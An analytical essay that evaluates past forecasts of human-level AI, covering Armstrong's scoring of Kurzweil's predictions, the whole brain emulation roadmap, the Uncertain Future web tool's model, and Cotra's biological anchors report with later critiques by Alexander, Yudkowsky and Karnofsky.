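Kurzweil's 1999 book contained well over a hundred other predictions, on subjects from roads to telephones. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split those for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong reports that nine of the 18 volunteers returned ratings. They judged 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

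Kurzweil scored his own predictions much higher. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he rated 89 of his 108 predictions "entirely correct" by the end of 2009 and another 13 "essentially correct", for a total of 102, or 94%. The lists differ because Armstrong split the text more finely. That can lower a score, since one false premise may make several statements wrong, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than fifty percentage points.

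In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019. 34 volunteers each rated about 91 of the 105 statements. About half of the ratings were "false", 15% were "weakly false", and 24% were "true" or "weakly true". The volunteers unanimously rejected five predictions, all about virtual reality and lifelike remote communication, such as phone calls that routinely include three-dimensional images. The statement they found most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

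Armstrong had told the volunteers to judge the predictions against the world of 2019, not the world at the time of rating. This was sensible because Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most teaching would be remote, and by the spring of 2020 the pandemic had briefly made both true. In *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*, Armstrong published the average rating and the spread for every statement, so readers can see where the volunteers disagreed.

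Armstrong still thought the 2009 results were much better than chance, because many of the predictions were specific and far from obvious in 1999. But he had no baseline to prove it, and nobody has shown how well an informed contemporary would have done. The software predictions seem to have held up better than the rest, which is odd for a forecaster whose method started from hardware. One reader of Armstrong's results pointed out in 2020 that live captions and usable machine translation had come true only in the previous few years, while computer chips made of carbon nanotubes still showed no sign of arriving.

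### Copying a brain

A brain can also serve as the design for an AI. Armstrong and Sotala class this as a plan, a prediction that anyone who decides to carry out certain steps will succeed. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the steps in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Researchers would slice and scan a preserved brain, use software to turn the images into a model of its cells and connections, and run the model on a computer.

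The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail the simulation must include. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished eleven levels of detail, from a rough model of the brain's main functions down to quantum physics. Most participants at the workshop behind the roadmap thought that one of the three levels below would be enough. The last column gives the year when Sandberg and Bostrom expected a $1 million computer to be able to simulate a brain at that level in real time.

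| Level of detail | FLOP per second | Memory (terabytes) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network: each neuron is a simple unit that fires or stays silent | 10^18 | 10^4 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology: adds the electrical currents in each part of the cell | 10^22 | 10^4 | 2033 |
| Metabolome: adds the concentrations of chemicals | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2044 |

The 2019 date was too early. A million dollars would buy about a thousand RTX 5080 cards at list price, leaving no money to connect them. Together they would reach 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second in 32-bit arithmetic, which is 18 times too slow. At 16 gigabytes each, they would have 16 terabytes of memory, about 600 times too little. Lower-precision arithmetic would nearly close the speed gap but would reduce the memory shortfall far less.

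Yet the lack of a wiring map is the more serious obstacle. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly a millionth of the volume of a human brain. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the 302-neuron roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986 and still cannot reproduce everything the worm does. A wiring diagram omits much of the information about how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience.

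In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues ran a basic spiking model on the fly's wiring diagram and correctly predicted how some of its feeding and grooming circuits respond. This suggests that the roadmap's least computationally demanding level is enough for some fly behaviours, though a fly's brain is far simpler than a human's.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling electrophysiology captured enough detail. That forecast is still unresolved. According to a list in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything*, Kurzweil predicted that computers would simulate the entire human brain by 2025, which did not happen.

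### Naming the late 2020s

The usual objection to all these forecasts is that fast hardware is little help in predicting when the software will arrive. Kurzweil and Legg partly accepted this. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil expected brain-speed hardware around 2020 but the software in 2029. Legg treated algorithms as the main uncertainty. Their AI dates therefore depended on a judgement about research that they could not derive from trends in computing speed.

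Defenders of the method point to its results. The AI Futures Project thinks Moravec, Kurzweil and especially Legg hold up well against what their contemporaries would probably have said. This argument has some merit. Kurzweil and Legg settled on the late 2020s for human-level AI around the turn of the century, when AI's most recent great successes were in chess. As late as 2014, the median answer from the most-cited AI scientists in Müller and Bostrom's survey was 2050. Anyone who took Legg seriously in 2009 would have been better prepared for the past five years than someone who took those scientists seriously.

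The hardware enthusiasts were also right that AI needed faster computers, which many AI researchers once denied. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, argued in the 1970s that existing computers were sufficient and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec's laboratory had a machine that ran about a million operations per second. At that speed, training GPT-3 would take about ten billion years. A much more efficient method may exist, but nobody has found one efficient enough for the computers of the 1970s.

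That is good evidence that computing power matters, but weaker evidence for the method's dates. Moravec used the same approach and got 2050. Kurzweil's late-2020s date has held up better than the hardware forecast it was based on, since AI became impressive before $1,000 bought anything close to his 10^16. There is also a selection effect, because people now remember the forecasters whose dates look good. In 2009 Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, asked Legg in the comments how he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when equally informed people disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew with the right background had similar estimates, but admitted that they were probably a biased sample. Two years later he put only a 90% chance on human-level AI by 2050, which left room for much later dates than his earlier window had.

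Kurzweil's own test is the Turing test, and whether a machine has passed it depends on the rules. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029, under rules that include two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass. The bet is still open.

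In 2011 Legg described his forecast as a log-normal curve, a lopsided bell with a long tail to the right, with the same most likely year and mean as before. If the curve starts when he made the forecast, it gives a 50% chance of human-level AGI by about the end of 2026, which is roughly now. If AGI has not arrived, that is 2 to 1 evidence against his forecast compared with one that gave AGI almost no chance of arriving this soon.

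Whether "roughly human level" AI has arrived depends on what Shane Legg meant by the phrase, which he called vague in 2011. He also predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did, which makes it harder to show that his forecast was wrong. His current definitions are more exact. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

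Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder. His forecast has barely changed if he meant minimal AGI in 2009, but it has moved later, to the early 2030s, if he meant full AGI.

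## Models that combine many separate estimates

The hardware forecasters calculated when computers would be fast enough, then guessed when someone would write the software. The Uncertain Future, the Singularity Institute's web tool, split that guess into smaller ones. Its simulations covered 2010 to 2070. Seven people did most of the work in the summer of 2008, according to the institute's *Uncertain Future*, a short description that accompanies the source code. The institute announced the release in December 2009.

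### What users had to estimate

The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines human-level AI as AI with broadly human capabilities. Such an AI could be worse than people at some things and would not have to be conscious. One way to build it would be to copy the brain in software, which programmers could do without understanding how the copy worked. The FAQ calls this "neuromorphic AI", a term engineers now use mostly for brain-like chips. It groups all other approaches into a single category, here called "other AI".

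| Subject | What the user estimated | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Chance that human-level AI is possible in principle | One probability |
| Hardware prices | Year when Moore's law stops | Normal curve |
| Brain copying | Computing power needed | Log-normal, the same for all years |
| Brain copying | Hardware budget of the best-funded project | Log-normal, the same for all years |
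| Brain copying | Year when scientists know enough about the brain | Log-normal, counted from 1950 |
| Other AI | Year of arrival | Log-normal, counted from 1950 |
| Disasters | Yearly rates of nuclear war and of other disasters that would set science back | Log-normal, with rates for 2010 and 2070 |
| Human enhancement | Five answers about embryo selection and other ways to make researchers more productive | Mostly log-normal |

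Under a log-normal curve, errors multiply instead of adding. If a user chose 2050 for other AI, a hundred years after the starting point, with a standard deviation of 0.2 powers of ten, one standard deviation was a factor of about 1.6. The hundred years could then easily be 63 or 158 instead, which gives a range from about 2013 to 2108.

Those numbers come from a ready-made curve that the institute based on a 1998 paper by Nick Bostrom. The curve also puts 13% of its probability before 2010, the year the simulation began, although no such AI existed by then. Every date curve starts in 1950, so a user who widens one to allow for late dates also moves probability into the past.

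The ready-made answers could also misrepresent the experts. The one for John Searle gave a 5% chance that human-level AI is possible. But Searle had argued that running a program is not enough for real thinking, however intelligently the machine behaves, and the tool defined human-level AI only by behaviour.

### One run with numbers

*A5 Math*, one of the tool's technical notes, gives the chance that someone has copied a brain by a particular year as

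P(brain copy) = P(possible) × P(enough hardware) × P(enough knowledge)

There is enough hardware when

computing power per dollar × budget ≥ computing power needed

Suppose a user in 2009 wants the probability for 2026. They expect a dollar to buy 10^12 FLOP per second by then, roughly the result of starting with 2009 graphics cards and doubling speed per dollar every two years. They think the best-funded project will have about $30 million (10^7.5) to spend on computers, and that copying a brain takes 10^18 FLOP per second. The project's expected computing surplus is then 12 + 7.5 − 18 = 1.5 powers of ten.

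If the standard deviations are 0.5 for the price, 0.5 for the budget and 1 for the requirement, the surplus has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.25 + 1) = 1.22. The chance that it is positive is then 89%. (The real program used a more complicated curve for prices, because it made progress level off gradually at the end of Moore's law.)

The other answers in this run are a 90% chance that AI is possible, a median of 2030 for knowledge of the brain (with a standard deviation of 0.04 powers of ten), and a median of 2050 for other AI (with a standard deviation of 0.1 powers of ten).

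| Step | Chance by 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI is possible | 90% |
| Enough hardware | 89% |
| Enough knowledge of the brain | 29% |
| Brain copy (the three multiplied) | 23% |
| Other AI | 12% |
| Either kind of AI | 32% |

*How your answers were used to produce the timeline above* explains that the program treated the two routes as independent, so the last line is 0.23 + 0.12 − 0.23 × 0.12. By that description, the user's answer about whether AI is possible affected only the estimate for brain copying. Someone who thought human-level AI had a 5% chance of being possible could still get a forecast above 50% that it would exist by 2050.

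The program then adjusted the date for human enhancement. In *A9 Math*, a base of 100,000 researchers does one "research year" of work per calendar year, and more productive researchers do more:

research years per year = A × (100,000 + extra researcher-equivalents) / 100,000

A is the gain from drugs, implants, better software and so on. The extra researcher-equivalents come from selecting embryos for scientific ability over several generations. If a thousand such children were born every year and each became ten times as productive as an ordinary scientist, ten years of births would double the pace of research once the children had grown up. The calculation has no diminishing returns, so a million researchers working for one year get as much done as a thousand working for a thousand years.

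*A10 Math* defines the tool's final graph as the chance that either AI or a disaster has ended "business as usual". With a disaster rate of 0.5% a year from 2010, the chance of a disaster by 2026 is 8%, which raises the final figure from 32% to 37%. Because a nuclear war would also have counted as a correct prediction, anyone who wanted to know when AI would arrive had to use an earlier graph.

Rerunning the example with real data shows that the detailed part contributed little. The RTX 5080 gives 5.6 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic, about 18 times less than the user expected. Entering that price as a known figure cuts the chance of enough hardware to 59% and the chance of either kind of AI to 25%. If the user also enters that neuroscientists still do not know enough to copy a human brain, the chance of a brain copy falls to zero and the forecast falls to 12%, the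 user's original guess about other AI.

### The case against single stories

Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, gave two reasons for building such a tool. The best-known futurists each concentrated on one scenario, although many combinations of events were plausible. People, even experts, also put too much confidence in scenarios they can easily picture. Kurzweil, for example, had published ranges of dates without saying how likely they were.

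If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance of happening as described, the whole scenario has a 33% chance. Rayhawk and colleagues found that when the program combined each user's answers, many users' own main scenarios received less than half of the total probability.

Kurzweil expected the software to come from brain scans, but it came from training networks on data, which is the kind of error they had warned about. A forecaster who had spread probability over several routes would have been better prepared.

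But the model also covered one scenario, copying a brain, in more detail than the others. Users answered three questions about it and a fourth about hardware prices, which affected only that scenario. For other AI, they gave a single curve. The authors' experience of the field may explain this, since the brain could at least be measured, while nobody could say how much computing power an unknown algorithm would need.

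Modern language models do not fit either description well. The FAQ says that other AI would have "a theory of intelligence as its guiding force". OpenAI had no such theory when it built GPT-3. It trained a large network on text and then tested what the network could do. Its developers did not need to understand the result in detail, an advantage that was supposed to be distinctive to copying a brain. Language models still count as other AI because nobody made them by copying a brain, but the FAQ described that category incorrectly.

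### Which questions mattered by 2026

The date for other AI mattered most, but the program gave users almost no help in estimating it. Doubling the expected speed of computers did not move the curve for other AI at all. Yet much of the effect of cheaper computing on AI came from letting companies train larger learning systems. Anyone who foresaw this in 2009 had to work out its effect on the date themselves and enter the result.

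The model also left out growth in spending. The budget was uncertain, but it stayed the same from 2010 to 2070 in each simulated history. The suggested budgets in *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI* ranged from $1 million or less to about $500 million. That range was reasonable for brain copying. The EU's Human Brain Project cost €600 million over a decade, according to Uptime Institute's *Neuromorphic computing* (2025), and that covered much more than computers.

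Companies building other AI spent far more. At $25,000 each, a low estimate, xAI's 100,000 H100 chips would have cost $2.5 billion, five times the largest amount suggested. If prices halve every two years, a tenfold increase in budget buys as much additional computing power as waiting nearly seven years, so ignoring spending growth can badly distort a forecast that depends on hardware.

The program also held the required computing power constant, which left out algorithmic progress. That is defensible for a brain emulation, although better simulation methods could reduce the requirement, but it would have been a serious mistake for learning systems.

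Embryo selection could not have mattered by now, whatever users entered, because the program counted selected researchers only from the age of 20. Even children conceived in 2010 would not have contributed before 2030. The method also depended on scientists making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which a group of experts had predicted in 2008 would happen between 2013 and 2018. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* still describes that step as the main technical obstacle. Better research software was more relevant, and one suggestion in the questionnaire was that it and better organisation could make science two to ten times as productive. But the program grouped that software with smart drugs and brain implants, so users could not forecast it separately.

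No nuclear war or comparable disaster has interrupted AI research. This is only weak evidence about the disaster estimates, since a risk of 1% a year from 2010 would have left an 85% chance of reaching 2026 without one.

The Uncertain Future cannot be given a Brier score because its users supplied the probabilities. It is also unknown whether the tool improved their forecasts. Finding out would require the same people's estimates from before and after they used it, and an agreed date for the arrival of human-level AI. At least one user resisted its influence. In an online discussion, he agreed that the tool was inaccurate and said his average date was still 2028.

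### Does splitting a question help?

The FAQ gives two modest reasons to build a forecast from separate estimates. A forecaster can compare the combined result with a direct estimate of the whole and, if they differ, look for the reason. Two people who disagree about AI can also find out whether they disagree about computers or about neuroscience. Neither benefit requires the combined forecast to be accurate.

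Psychologists have tested whether splitting a problem into factors also improves accuracy. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported experiments in which 280 people estimated quantities with known answers. Splitting helped when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but otherwise it often made estimates worse. It should therefore help with estimating the computing power of a brain. A date for AI is harder to estimate this way because nobody knows all the factors.

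The gain also depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose a forecast multiplies four quantities, each with a typical error of half a power of ten. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product has a typical error of √4 × 0.5 = 1 power of ten, or a factor of 10. If one mistaken belief causes all four errors, the typical error is 4 × 0.5 = 2 powers of ten, or a factor of 100.

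The paper acknowledges that its inputs are not independent. In its example, if copying a brain requires copying individual neurons, scientists will need both more computing power and more knowledge than if a coarser copy is enough.

For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a coarse copy of the brain is enough and a 50% chance that a fine copy is necessary. If a coarse copy is enough, there is a 90% chance of having enough hardware by some date and a 50% chance of having enough knowledge. If a fine copy is necessary, both chances are 10%. The average chances are 50% for hardware and 30% for knowledge, and multiplying them gives 15%. The correct answer is 23%, the average of 0.9 × 0.5 and 0.1 × 0.1, so assuming independence understates the chance of a brain copy by about a third.

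Correlation between the two routes would cause the opposite error. If the same things make both kinds of AI easy or hard, they will tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of getting at least one is lower than the program calculated. The two errors might partly offset each other, but users could not check this because the program had no setting for correlation.

This was part of a wider objection from users. One complained that users could change the parameters but not the structure, and that Rayhawk and colleagues had chosen many assumptions because they were easy to compute. The authors conceded much of this. The FAQ says that "the world doesn't fit into a web app", and they described freezing one structure before choosing the numbers. They hoped to build a platform where people could add and change parts. Cotra's much more detailed 2020 report had a similar problem, since it also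 fixed some of its parameters in advance.

A user can allow for the possibility that a model's structure is wrong by taking a weighted average of its answer and another forecast. Suppose a model gives 99%, and the user thinks there is a 10% chance that its structure is wrong, in which case they would say 50%. Their overall probability should be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94%. The user who had complained about the structure considered a 99% forecast a classic sign that someone had skipped this step. Averaging limits overconfidence, but it doesn't identify the mechanism that the model left out. In 2009, a user could have doubted the whole model and still not thought of training a network on the internet.

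In 2014, Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the brain emulation roadmap, applied a similar approach to emulation alone. His Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates when emulation would become possible with those values, and repeats the process many times. The median date was around 2060, assuming emulation ever happens.

Monte Carlo models can easily handle shared causes, but only those the programmer thinks of. In the example above, the programmer can randomly draw the necessary level of detail once in each simulated history and use it to set both the hardware and the knowledge requirements, which would correct the 15% to 23%. Sandberg's forecast date is still decades away, and his model was not meant to predict the other kinds of AI that have advanced much faster.

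## How much computation human-level AI would need

By 2020 researchers had measured how the computation needed to train a neural network rises with its size. These measurements were not available in 2009, when The Uncertain Future was made. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, combined them with estimates of how much computing brains do. She used these to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, if researchers had a few years to work on it.

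In the 2021 AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, at about 30% a year instead of 3%. She had in mind either AI that could take over a wide range of jobs or an automated scientist that could do the hardest parts of research. She used the year somebody could afford the training run as a stand-in for the year such AI arrives.

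### The six anchors

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing done by a brain from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
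| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computing done by all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second. Over 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, that comes to 10^24 FLOP, only about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Cotra raised the median a thousandfold, partly because programs learn much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, for example, processed as much text in training as a person could read in about a hundred lifetimes.

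Ajeya Cotra estimated that nervous systems performed a total of 10^41 FLOP over the course of evolution. She assumed that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, that the average one was about as simple as a nematode worm and performed 10^4 FLOP per second, and that 10^16 seconds had passed since the first nervous systems.

The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. They assume a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times the estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The formula for training it is

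training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

Here F is the number of FLOP the model uses per second of its own experience, P is the number of parameters, and 1,700 × P^0.8 is the number of training examples, estimated from earlier networks. H is the effective horizon length, the number of seconds of experience in each example. With Cotra's central values, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 examples. Training takes about 6 × 10^30 FLOP if each example lasts one second, and 2 × 10^38 FLOP if each lasts a year.

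The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters, 7.5 × 10^8. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, and that researchers might find a similar shortcut. Cotra doubted this because, by the same reasoning, a model that learned new video games as quickly as a person would have cost less than $3 million to train in 2020, and nobody had built one. She estimated that training an ordinary neural network to do this would cost about $200 million.

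### How long a model waits for feedback

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. The horizon length is the amount of experience a model needs to show whether a change has made it better or worse. A language model's prediction of the next word can be scored immediately, but it may take years to see whether someone who starts a company has done well.

Ajeya Cotra argued that a transformative model might need long training horizons because it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. The standard training method was far less efficient, so researchers would have to train the model to be a good learner. People inherited that ability from evolution, which tested each change over a generation, so an AI might need training examples that each last months or years.

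There were also several ways to shorten the wait for feedback. People can reward a model for steps that they expect to pay off later, much as adults praise children for doing homework. A long decision can be a chain of short pieces of reasoning that a model can learn separately. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts much longer.

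Most training would mix short and long examples, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the examples goes to behaviours that last about a second, the same share of the remainder to behaviours ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if the share is 20%.

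### From anchors to dates

Each anchor is a wide probability distribution, and some originally put meaningful probability on amounts of compute that companies could already afford. Cotra ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the compute used for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27. If so little were enough, she argued, some company would already have built transformative AI or at least made a lot of money trying. This change removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, which raised its median to 10^28 FLOP, and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

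She then combined the distributions:

chance that C FLOP is enough = sum over anchors of (weight × chance that C is enough under that anchor)

The short-horizon anchor, for example, has a weight of 20% and a median of 10^31 FLOP, so it adds 10 percentage points to the probability that a run of 10^31 FLOP would be enough. The lifetime anchor adds most of its 5 points, and the other anchors add smaller amounts. Averaging the FLOP figures themselves would have been a mistake, because 10^41, even with a weight of only 10%, would have determined almost the entire average.

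Cotra turned the requirement into dates by estimating how fast algorithms would improve and how fast affordable computing would grow. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the requirement was above the evolution anchor. Her forecast gave transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, with a median of about 2050. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists her probabilities as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

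In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised the chance to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She now required only AI that could automate AI research, because she expected it to lead soon to the other capabilities. She also thought it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough, and AI had improved faster than she expected. She did not choose an even earlier date because of possible regulation, the huge investment required and the difficulty of turning capable AI into economic growth.

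A reader of *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* calculated that the new numbers imply a 23% chance of transformative AI arriving in the four years after 2036 if it has not arrived by then. If it has not arrived by 2040, the chance over the next ten years is only 20%. A sharp slowdown in computing growth around 2040 would explain the drop, but the reader thought it too steep.

In a November 2023 discussion with two other forecasters, Cotra gave a median of 13 years for AI that could do 99% of the jobs people then did fully remotely. That would be about 2036, though for a different milestone.

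### The anchors after six years

The leading companies no longer publish how much compute their largest training runs use, but outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, uses measured growth rates of 3.6-fold a year for training compute and threefold a year for algorithmic progress. Six years of growth from GPT-3 at those rates gives 7 × 10^26 FLOP of actual compute and 5 × 10^29 FLOP of effective compute, which includes algorithmic progress. Effective compute is the right figure to compare with the anchors, because the anchors are based on 2020 algorithms.

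| Anchor | Median FLOP | Actual compute, 2026 | Effective compute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime (after the cut) | 10^28 | 15 times too small | Passed by a factor of 50 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 15,000 times too small | 20 times too small |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 5 million times too small | 6,000 times too small |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 50 million times too small | 60,000 times too small |
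| Long horizon | 10^38 | 10^11 times too small | 2 × 10^8 times too small |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^14 times too small | 2 × 10^11 times too small |

Effective compute has passed only the lifetime anchor, and even that depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. At the slower rate Cotra assumed, effective compute would still be slightly below 10^28.

The world economy is still growing at about 3% a year, so passing the lifetime anchor has not brought transformative AI as Ajeya Cotra defined it. We learn little from this about the rest of her forecast. If we repeat her 2020 argument and remove the half of the lifetime anchor's probability that lies below its median, its weight falls from 5% to 2.6% and the other weights barely change. A model trained this year could also take several years to affect economic growth.

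If effective compute kept growing at the same rate, it would reach the short-horizon median in about 2028 and the medium-horizon median in about 2031. The four smallest anchors together have 65% of the weight, so most of the forecast has yet to be tested.

Some of the assumptions behind the anchors are easier to check, and the assumed model size looks too large. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, one of the few big models whose size is public, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At five tokens a second, roughly the speed of human reading, it uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per second. That is 30,000 times less than Cotra assumed for a transformative model. The leading American models are probably larger, but even a model a hundred times larger than Kimi K2 would use 300 times less than Cotra assumed.

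In 2020, Cotra thought the lifetime anchor would most plausibly be right if a model of 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per second, trained with a very short horizon, were enough. She considered this quite unlikely because it would mean engineers had designed something much more efficient than a brain. Models of about this size now write software and solve hard mathematics problems. She also treated a network's parameters as roughly equivalent to synapses, the connections between neurons. A mouse has about 10^12 synapses, as many as Kimi K2 has parameters, so the comparison is a poor guide to what a model can do.

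Cotra's forecast underestimated how much training data a model of a given size would need. In her update, she noted that DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study had found that the number of examples should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, P, rather than to P^0.8 as she had assumed. At Chinchilla's usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, her brain-sized model would need about nine times as many examples as her formula gives. But one reader argued that the study pointed to a smaller model. On this view, brains may be so large because a lifetime provides so little data, and a much smaller network could compensate by training on far more. The success of trillion-parameter models fits this argument well.

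The evidence on horizons also favours the anchors that require less computation. Companies still do much of their training by having models predict the next token, although since 2024 they have added a lot of practice on whole tasks, with feedback at the end. The resulting models can complete some tasks that take a person a day or more. This suggests that Cotra gave the short-horizon anchor too little weight, but it doesn't show how much computation transformative AI requires, because the abilities that models still lack may be the ones that need long horizons.

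### Cancelling errors

Alexander now thinks the arguments about strange anchors mattered less than they seemed to. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving the most plausible one, a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days, near the middle. Removing all the others barely changes the forecast. He leaves open whether the method was working as intended or was just lucky.

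The anchors cancel largely because of how Cotra weighted them. She put 35% on anchors below the medium-horizon one and 35% above it, counting "none of these". Those weights place the median near the medium-horizon anchor, whatever the evolution and lifetime figures are. The cancellation therefore reflects her judgement about which anchors were plausible, and would have happened even if every anchor had been wrong.

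It also works only for the median. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 came mostly from the low-computation anchors, and the chance of none by 2100 came mostly from the high-computation ones. When Alexander tried his own settings in Cotra's spreadsheet in 2022, four of the anchors gave dates between 2030 and 2070, but under the long-horizon and evolution anchors, transformative AI would probably not arrive this century.

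Alexander also argues that the choice of horizon matters little compared with the speed of algorithmic progress, but the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. Crossing that gap takes nearly 13 years at the 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute that he attributes to Cotra, and about seven years at the 10.7-fold growth he now accepts.

He thinks time horizons have already ruled out the short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds, because AI can do tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI. He is confusing what a trained model can do with how long it waited for feedback in training. A model that learned mostly from one-token predictions and can now do a day's work is evidence for short training horizons. To rule out the short-horizon anchor, companies would have to train models with well over 10^31 FLOP of effective compute and still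 fail to reach AGI.

It is too early to call the middle of Cotra's distribution correct. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the requirement will probably have been close to 10^31 FLOP, about 1/3,000 of the medium-horizon anchor. Her distribution includes that figure, but it spans more than 17 orders of magnitude, so it would include almost any answer. Alexander is somewhat reassured that the model, with corrected growth rates, gives a date near 2030, which matches current opinion. But current opinion is also a forecast, and many of today's forecasters learned to think about the problem from Cotra's report.

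Later estimates of the computation required are no more precise. In the comments on *A compute based framework for thinking about the future*, one participant gave a central estimate of 10^32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If algorithms improved threefold a year, that is equivalent to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP using 2020 algorithms, a tenth of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

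### What a brain can tell a forecaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the amount of computing in a brain is no guide to how much AI will need, because engineers will not build AI the way evolution built brains. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI by asking when a computer could draw 20 watts. Alexander's 2022 review adds the analogy of a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the moon.

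Yudkowsky also doubted that better algorithms simply divide the compute requirement by some number each year. If they did, a team using 2006 methods and more computing power could have matched AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016. His challenge, which *Bio Anchors* quotes, was to play professional-level Go with 2006 technology and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. Researchers in 2006 were only starting to learn how to train networks with several layers, so they would almost certainly have failed.

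This is a good argument against running the model backwards from 2020. It is weaker against Cotra's forecast, which depends on whether the methods of 2020 would be enough at a large enough scale. She thought there was about an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor, or something requiring less computation, would work with those methods. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a new paradigm long before anyone could afford such large training runs.

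That paradigm has not appeared. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies have made most of the progress since 2020 by using more computing power and improving existing methods. The closest thing to a break came in 2024, when they began training models to reason at length before answering, but these models are still large networks that learn by gradient descent, as GPT-3 did. Yudkowsky's account of how AI would advance has therefore held up worse than Cotra's so far, although his conclusion that 2050 was too late looks better than her median. He thought human-level AI could arrive early either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it, and the first now looks more likely. He gave few dates or probabilities, so his forecast is hard to score.

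His point about brains has held up better than his point about paradigms. Cotra was right that computing power would drive progress, but she could have learned that from the scaling of neural networks, without any biology. She used biology to estimate how large the model would need to be, and of her assumptions, that one now looks furthest from the models companies have built.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the report. He agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI in one giant run of trial and error, and that computing power was probably not the only obstacle. But he thought the anchors could show which probabilities were hard to justify.

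| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
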